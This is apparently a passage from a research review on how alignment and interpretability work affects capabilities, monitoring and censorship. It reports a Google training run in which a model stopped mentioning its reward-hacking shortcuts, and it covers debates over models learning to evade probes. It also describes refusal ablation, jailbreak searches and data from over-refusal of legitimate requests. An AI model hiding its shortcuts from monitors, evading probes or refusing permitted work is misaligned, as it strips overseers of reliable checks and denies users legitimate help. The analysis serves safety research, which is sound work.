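The influence continued in a second design, Hyena. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) built on H3 and made the tests harder, for example by using more symbols, to find out whether a design's ranking on these low-compute tests would predict its quality in a language model. Hyena matched a transformer with 335 million parameters while using 20% less training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.8 = 1.25, much smaller than the estimates of around 10 for reasoning training.

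This figure is for passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and Hyena saves more computation on longer ones. When a text grows 32-fold, from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, the computation needed for attention rises about 1,000-fold. Hyena's computation grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length, so it rises only about 47-fold. At 64,000 tokens, Poli and colleagues measured their layer as 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention. A gain like this could matter a great deal for a model that has to read a whole codebase, though it hardly affects a short exam question.

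Interpretability researchers therefore helped others design more efficient networks, mainly by supplying a good diagnostic test. Their contribution is hard to separate from the rest of the work. These experiments also used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain.

The case started an argument among alignment researchers about which interpretability projects to pursue and whether to publish them. Some think that general research on how transformers work will mostly benefit capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities and capability improvements are easier to find. They prefer research on narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values. One reply is that if capability improvements are easy to find, one more adds little, whereas alignment has so few workable methods that one more could be very valuable. Defenders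 of general research add that narrow projects can only address problems people have already thought of. The narrower project still seems safer when researchers would learn roughly as much from either about the danger that worries them.

### Steering a model while it answers or learns

Developers can steer a trained model each time it answers. Researchers have used this to change a model's tone, character traits and truthfulness. A single steering vector holds too little information to teach a model chemistry, so if steering raises a test score, the model is probably making better use of what it already knows.

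A reviewer should compare the steered model with the same model given a well-written instruction to do the same thing. If "check each step before answering" raises the score as much as the steering vector does, steering has added little ability that a customer couldn't already get. The comparison should also keep answer lengths similar, as in other tests of ability.

Steering during training can have more lasting effects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem that models learn more from people's preferences than anyone intended. If the helpful answers that raters prefer also happen to be flattering, the model may learn to flatter.

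Bhalla and colleagues look for such lessons before training starts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, and test which features distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A developer can then decide which differences the model should learn. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used public set of preferences, made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after fine-tuning alone.

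They describe four ways to stop a model learning an unwanted trait:

- Remove the examples, or parts of examples, that teach the trait.
- Add an instruction asking for the trait during training. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which developers leave out afterwards.
- Steer the model towards the trait during training. Since the activations already contain it, the model has little reason to learn it.
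- Subtract a feature's score from the reward.

The last of these changes the reward *r* for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*s*(*x*, *y*)

where *s* measures how strongly the answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. For example, suppose a plain answer has a reward of 1.0 and a flattering one 1.5. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, ideal RLHF would multiply the odds of the flattering answer against the plain one by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. If the flattering answer has *s* = 1, the plain one has *s* = 0 and λ is 0.5, both rewards become 1.0 and training leaves the odds unchanged.

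To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Altering the data for 5% of prompts was enough to teach the model each trait. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, but removing individual words worked less reliably for traits that affected a whole answer.

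These methods help with safety because they let developers see and correct what they are about to teach a model, but they can also be used for almost any other purpose. Reversing the sign of a correction strengthens a trait instead of weakening it, and Bhalla and colleagues used their methods both to improve a model's safeguards and to make it more playful. Someone with bad aims could presumably use them to weaken the safeguards.

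Goodfire, an interpretability company, sets out a more ambitious version in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In one example, a model learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both the mathematics and the slang, and Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep only the mathematics. It hopes that models will eventually learn from an expert's written comments and need far fewer examples. If that works, the side effect on capabilities could be much larger than any interpretability has produced so far, because efficient learning would help with nearly every task.

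### Using activations as a reward

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire have already used interpretability to train a model to make fewer false claims. Checking the facts in a long answer normally takes a person or a capable model with web search, and doing that millions of times is too expensive. They wanted to know whether probes could do most of the checking.

They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, and a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, labelled sample answers with the help of web search, and the team trained the probes to reproduce its labels. The system works as follows:

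1. One probe reads Gemma's activations as it writes and locates each claim that could be checked.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the system shows Gemma the claim in a separate conversation and asks it to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and the other for corrections. The system multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance, which the original Gemma provides.
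5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma towards responses with higher scores.

When the finished system answers a question, it can generate 32 responses to each suspect claim, use the probes to choose the best one, and insert that response into the answer before Gemma continues.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, or false claims, than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which seems to have made Gemma hallucinate less in the text that followed. The remaining 13 came from resolving the hallucinations directly.

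The relevant figure for comparing the same model before and after training is therefore closer to 10% than to 58%. When Prasad and colleagues ran the monitor and inserted corrections with the original Gemma, without any reinforcement learning, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. Anyone who can run the probes can thus get a large part of the benefit. But even in the finished version, the monitor caught only 56% of the false claims, and Gemma mishandled 42% of the claims the monitor caught.

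The low cost of the rewards is the most important result for capabilities. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The comparison covers only the rewards, and the team still needed Gemini's labels to build the probes. Even so, rewards this cheap could make reinforcement learning practical for many tasks that no program can check.

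The probes also detected things that Gemma couldn't report. In one test, the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each false claim. Using the probes to choose among them succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini, a stronger model, which may explain some of this advantage.

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained model performed about as well as the original on ten standard benchmarks. Nine scores changed by a point or less, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. But some of these tests could hardly have detected a change. In their setup, the original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH, whereas Google reports 83.8%. It scored 26.3% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, the results make a large general gain or loss unlikely.

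Other checks are more reassuring. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by becoming vague. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time.

Customers notice false claims and will pay to avoid them, so companies have good reasons to fund this research themselves. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the same approach to reduce sycophancy, a safety problem, and to shorten code, which is mainly a convenience.

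### Whether training on internals spoils them as a check

Many alignment researchers worry less about the added capability than about losing interpretability as a safeguard. They want to keep probes out of training so that the probes can serve as an independent test of the trained model. If developers train a model to satisfy a probe, it may learn to produce the same bad behaviour in a form that the probe can't detect. Some in the field call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

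Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* against a general taboo on such research. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow rewarding behaviour but forbid rewarding internals. Internals might even reveal what behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test.

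Critics in the comments on Nanda's post replied that the order of the checks matters. Developers who train only on behaviour can still look for problems in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they may have no independent way to tell whether the model has improved or is hiding the problem. One critic expected companies to adopt any profitable method unless someone had already shown that it hides problems, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

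The risk of training against a probe depends heavily on how developers use its reading. In the most direct method, they calculate how each weight affects the reading and adjust the weights accordingly, which also gives the model information about how to fool the probe. Using the reading only as a reward provides less of this information. Nanda finds the reward method less worrying, but a commenter predicted that a model trained directly against one probe will probably learn to evade only that probe, while one trained by reward may learn to evade others too. Researchers could settle this by training models both ways and testing them with probes not used in training.

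Nanda is more concerned about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes. Retraining closes each loophole as it appears, but over time it may push the model towards representations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. The risk also depends on what behaviour is being trained. Nanda considers training a model to write tidier code fairly harmless, but thinks that training it not to exploit flaws in its tasks might make deception in general harder to detect.

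Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail. If developers delete the pirate slang from each training update, for example, the model still learns it another way. The company argues that better designs avoid working against the training process, and that developers could train with fast tools and reserve slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that different tools may miss the same problems, and that its proposals need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, but its hallucination experiment provides some evidence.

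In that experiment, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by changing what it wrote. This probably explains why the probes still worked after training, when they were about equally good at choosing responses whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. But the same design makes the result weak evidence about training on a model's live activations, which the model could change to raise its reward. Prasad and colleagues also say that the safeguard might eventually fail with more training.

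### Google's accidental penalty

A Google training run shows what can go wrong when developers penalise a signal they also want to monitor, in this case the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details.

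During the run, the model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating fairly measure how often it happened, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

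In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. Both runs were separate from Google's released models, and the first was small, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

The case supports the critics' main fear, but it doesn't settle what would happen with activations. A model can easily leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut. A feature that the model needs in order to act may be harder to hide, since removing it could also prevent the behaviour. Nobody yet knows how much protection this gives, or whether it lasts through long training runs.

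Google could detect the problem because it could also recognise shortcuts by examining the solutions. Prasad and colleagues also had a separate check, because they could use Gemini to look up whether a claim was true. A reviewer can reasonably approve training on internals when such a check exists and the developer repeats it after training, along with a new probe of a different kind. Deception is much harder to check because a developer may have no outside record of what the model intended. If probes are the only evidence of deception, training against them could make that evidence unreliable.

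## Judging refusal training and its removal

Research on model internals has weakened refusal training, a widely used safeguard, by giving anyone with a model's weights a simple way to undo it. How much harm this did depends on how well refusals protected open-weight models before, and on what people can do with an altered model that they couldn't do without one.

### What refusal training leaves in the model

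Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but removes little of what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The abilities seem to have changed, but a little training on a related task brings them back.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on questions about creating biological threats in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The version meant for release refused to answer and scored zero. They then trained a copy to stop refusing, search the web and do better at biology, and it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the improvement came from the extra training and some from the model no longer refusing.

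Capability side effects are a minor concern with refusal training. In the studies of reasoning models, it tended to make models slightly worse at other tasks and quicker to refuse harmless requests. A reviewer mainly has to judge whether the protection lasts and how much it hinders legitimate users.

### A single direction and the cost of removing it

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, and strengthening that direction made the model refuse even harmless requests. Deleting it only slightly reduced the models' abilities, so refusal seems largely separate from knowledge.

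Refusal ablation makes a model much more useful to anyone whose requests it used to refuse, though it doesn't raise the model's test scores. Some of these people have legitimate reasons for asking. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) give the example of soldiers who need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

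FitzGerald and colleagues work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military use. For their main test, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the questions, the most of the 31 public models tested, while several OpenAI and Amazon models answered fewer than 5%.

EdgeRunner's own model, built on the smaller version of gpt-oss, answered only 3.0%. After refusal ablation it answered 69.5%, with an average relative loss of 2% on ten other military tests. In a selection of the edited versions, higher answer rates came with larger losses.

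| Military questions answered | Average change on other military tests | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original model) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (most heavily edited) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The heaviest edits did so much damage that the answer rate fell again. Heavily edited models wrote out their reasoning at the usual length but got it wrong more often. Some losses were also larger than the averages suggest. The version that answered 69.5% of the military questions lost 13% of its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

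The claim that refusal ablation barely reduces a model's abilities is therefore true only up to a point. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that different kinds of refusal depend on partly different patterns, which may explain this limit. Removing nearly every refusal would then mean changing more of the model.

FitzGerald and colleagues call ablation a stopgap. They would prefer to train a military model without the safety data that teaches it to refuse military questions, while keeping other safety behaviour. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in building such models, but the losses it measured support the recommendation.

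The results also suggest that an army or other organisation hardly needs refusal ablation if it can choose a less restrictive model or train its own. DeepSeek R1 answered almost as many questions without any editing. Another EdgeRunner model, which the company fine-tuned from a Mistral model, answered 63.7% without ablation.

### Whether the finding made much difference

Hobbyists and criminals have fewer resources than an army, but they could also use fine-tuning as an alternative. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 models with refusals removed among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new modified models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

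The jump in new originals that 10a Labs reported came after the release of the one-command tool and nearly a year and a half after Arditi and colleagues published their study. Before the tool, altering a model this way took some knowledge of how transformers work. Afterwards, the number of people and groups producing such models grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period since its release, when an average of 338 originals appeared each month, roughly 180 a month were made with the tool and 155 in other ways. The second figure is well above the earlier average of 89 a month, so the tool probably wasn't the only cause of the growth. This estimate is rough because 10a Labs found no sign of which method was used for about a fifth of the originals. Some of the tool's users would also have made their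 models without it.

What people do with altered models matters more than how many exist. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended an altered model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, before the one-command tool existed, as altered models were becoming easier to install on an ordinary computer. The difficulty of using altered models seems to have limited these applications more than any shortage of such models.

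This evidence suggests that the discovery made altered models easier to make and more common, mostly among people who lacked the skill or patience for fine-tuning. It probably made little difference to capable criminals.

Few developers seem to have acted on the study's warning about relying on refusals in open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model they know of whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

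Repackaging makes altered models hard to take down. Other people copy each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on home computers. But three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found, so acting against the accounts that repackage models would affect far more of the supply than pursuing each producer. However, one of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies of its models are still in circulation.

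### How much harm altered models can do

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that people will misuse open models on a large scale, but it isn't evidence about refusal ablation in language models.

For language models, the evidence mostly concerns developers' intentions. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. 10a Labs used another language model to sort the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The publication of a hacking tool also doesn't show that anyone used it in a successful attack.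 Most of the applications attracted little attention, with about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, or about seven each on average.

Some open models will attempt harmful tasks with little or no alteration. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Its limited skill was a greater obstacle, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the leading models. In one test involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

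If ability is the main limit, a developer needs to know how capable an attacker could make a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this by using OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

The retrained model refused almost nothing, and removing its refusals had little effect on its general ability. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. Training it for hacking brought no clear improvement. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

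According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat.

These tests are far more informative than a count of refusals, but they can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets, and they thought further pretraining on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous. Because they didn't retrain the rival open models, they probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. They warned that even small open models might eventually cross the threshold if progress continued.

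Test scores also don't measure the practical difficulty of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

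Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

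The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of that period couldn't quickly turn a novice into a skilled virologist. It can't rule out a substantial effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also didn't test people with substantial laboratory experience, who might benefit more or less than novices.

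The trial's results are also becoming dated. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. On that estimate, open models had caught up with those in the trial by about March 2026. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about the altered models of 2025, but much less about those available to download now.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

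Because refusals are easy to remove, researchers have looked for safeguards that still work when an attacker has the model's weights. One option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

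On questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained resistant to this training for far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

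This is impressive, but an attacker could continue for longer. The longest of these attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which many people could afford to rent. Suitable text may be harder to find. The relatively harmless data and tests used for such experiments cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents at once. However, someone who can already find the right documents may gain less from the model.

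Filtering training data seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that some of their models became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, whereas building a weapon requires precise knowledge that appears in few documents. If so, filtering has the opposite strengths to refusal training, which changes a model's disposition but leaves its knowledge in place, so a developer has reason to use both.

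Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover from a model that already has it. It takes less compute than pretraining a new model, but the results have been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, a much higher alignment tax than O'Brien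 and colleagues measured for filtering. Harmless changes can also undo the protection. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a much larger scale and for a subject that is harder to separate from ordinary work. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the company removed hacking-related material from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

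On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a similar version trained without these cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). General improvements in the model evidently raised the score much more than the filtering lowered it.

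By Moonshot's own standard, the filtering still helped. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been clearly better at hacking than DeepSeek's model instead of slightly worse. This limits the release's marginal risk, but only as long as other developers show similar restraint.

The cuts appear to have reduced the model's ordinary programming ability only slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would have to give the unfiltered version the same test to measure the alignment tax properly. The cuts probably also made the model less useful for defence, since a company looking for flaws in its own software needs many of the same skills as an attacker. Moonshot itself argues that open models can help more organisations secure their systems.

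The 9.5-point drop also doesn't show how long the protection would last. Biology facts come from a fairly small set of documents, but a strong programmer can work out a good deal about hacking from general knowledge of software, and a model may be able to as well. A skill that remains at 81% could be much easier to restore than one that has fallen to chance. Before treating this kind of filtering as a lasting safeguard, a reviewer should ask for the hacking score after a determined attempt to retrain the model.

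## Asking who else could direct the model

Intact safeguards can also do harm, because the people who control a model decide what it withholds. These people include the developer's managers and any government with power over the company.

### What counts as misuse

Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which distorts facts or slants answers, often without users noticing. All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so they needed a test for when this becomes misuse. They propose two conditions, either of which is enough:

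- The use violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression or access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decision or challenge it.

Refusing to explain how to build a bomb meets neither condition, while refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre meets the first. Hate speech is harder to classify because societies disagree about where free speech ends, and Ball and Hackemann accept that the test won't settle such cases. The second condition is also hard to apply. Nearly every company profits from training decisions it keeps secret, so a reviewer has to show that users lose something.

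### Three places to apply control

Ball and Hackemann's comparison of the three stages of control also covers the access and expertise that each one requires.

| | Filtering training data | Preference training | Controls on the running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
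| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering training data is useful to censors because users can't easily get around it. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article on Chinese companies that remove "problematic" material from their training text and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

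A state can also influence foreign models by controlling what people publish in its language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Such influence could occur without any developer intending it or using an alignment technique.

Preference training lets whoever controls a model steer it more precisely. A company can choose raters who share its views, or skip the raters and rewrite the principles that guide a method like constitutional AI. In May 2024, China's internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

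Controls on the running service are the quickest to change. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann write that Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler. In another episode, Grok promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann consider this deliberate, but xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Either way, a few lines of text changed a widely used chatbot's answers, and whoever wrote the "politically incorrect" line probably did not foresee its full effect.

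Filters can be just as abrupt. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot erased some answers while displaying them.

### Checking the Chinese figures

Ball and Hackemann's evidence includes China's rules for chatbots. The regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives safe answers. The company must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

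These numbers come from a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, which attributed them to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", as quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets much lower figures. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. Assessors try 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%. A later *Wall Street Journal* report by Woo, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, also gives a smaller number.

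The figures don't necessarily conflict, because companies may prepare far more questions than the minimum, and the standard took effect more than a year after the first article. The practice itself is well supported, but the larger numbers are best treated as a report of what some companies faced in 2024.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), shows how closely safety and censorship can be linked. It names more than 30 safety risks, including some that any safety team would list, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information. It also covers how a model should answer questions about China's history and political system. A company can use one training process to meet both kinds of requirement.

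### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

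The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so it doesn't simply reflect weaker technology. Switching between Chinese and English made less difference than where a model came from, which suggests that Chinese training text can't fully explain the gap. The model that refused least, ChatGLM, was the only Chinese one released before the government's 2023 rules. These findings fit the view that regulation caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove it.

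Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese.

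The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). This held even when the requests supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly concentrated on posts that could bring people together and often left criticism alone. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

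American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones, although the Board sent the requests from Australia.

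The Board could not identify the cause. Claude Opus 4 explained one refusal partly by saying that protest material might put people at risk. A model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, but ordinary training to avoid harm could plausibly lead a model to refuse such requests, since criticising a dictator is dangerous. If so, a safety team could help a censor without either of them intending it.

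Counting refusals misses some forms of control. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests made in Chinese, for instance by pointing users to official channels, but only 2% of those made in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that on 32 sensitive questions in Chinese, a Qwen model gave the Communist Party's framing 94% of the time and DeepSeek did so 78% of the time. An auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded most of these answers as compliance.

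### Whether better methods help censors

Alignment techniques can be useful to censors, although sceptics argue that a government can simply ban a model instead. China blocks Western chatbots, but it also wants a successful AI industry, so it needs domestic models that people can use for almost everything except forbidden politics. According to a *Financial Times* article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, models may decline no more than 5% of the questions in official safety tests. A crude keyword filter would struggle to meet that limit while blocking what the regulator wants blocked.

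Censorship, in effect, carries an alignment tax too. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials are reluctant to regulate heavily in case China falls behind the United States. Research that makes refusals more precise reduces this tax, but nobody has measured by how much, and Chinese companies could have developed many of the same methods themselves.

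Another objection is that courts and constitutions prevent such abuse in democracies. The European Union, for example, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. Ball and Hackemann answer that laws protect people only where a state is willing and able to enforce them. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but it might partly protect a company that slants its own model.

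Some people would go further and stop alignment research, arguing that jailbreaks help citizens get around censorship, as virtual private networks do. Liu and colleagues found that current refusals are easy to evade. In a separate test on authoritarian politics, an automated search for new wordings overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals of English requests. But criminals can evade refusals in the same way. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, with independent tests for censorship and enough competing models to give users a choice. Competition does little for people whose government blocks the alternatives, but outsiders can test a model without its developer's help, as Pan and Xu did.

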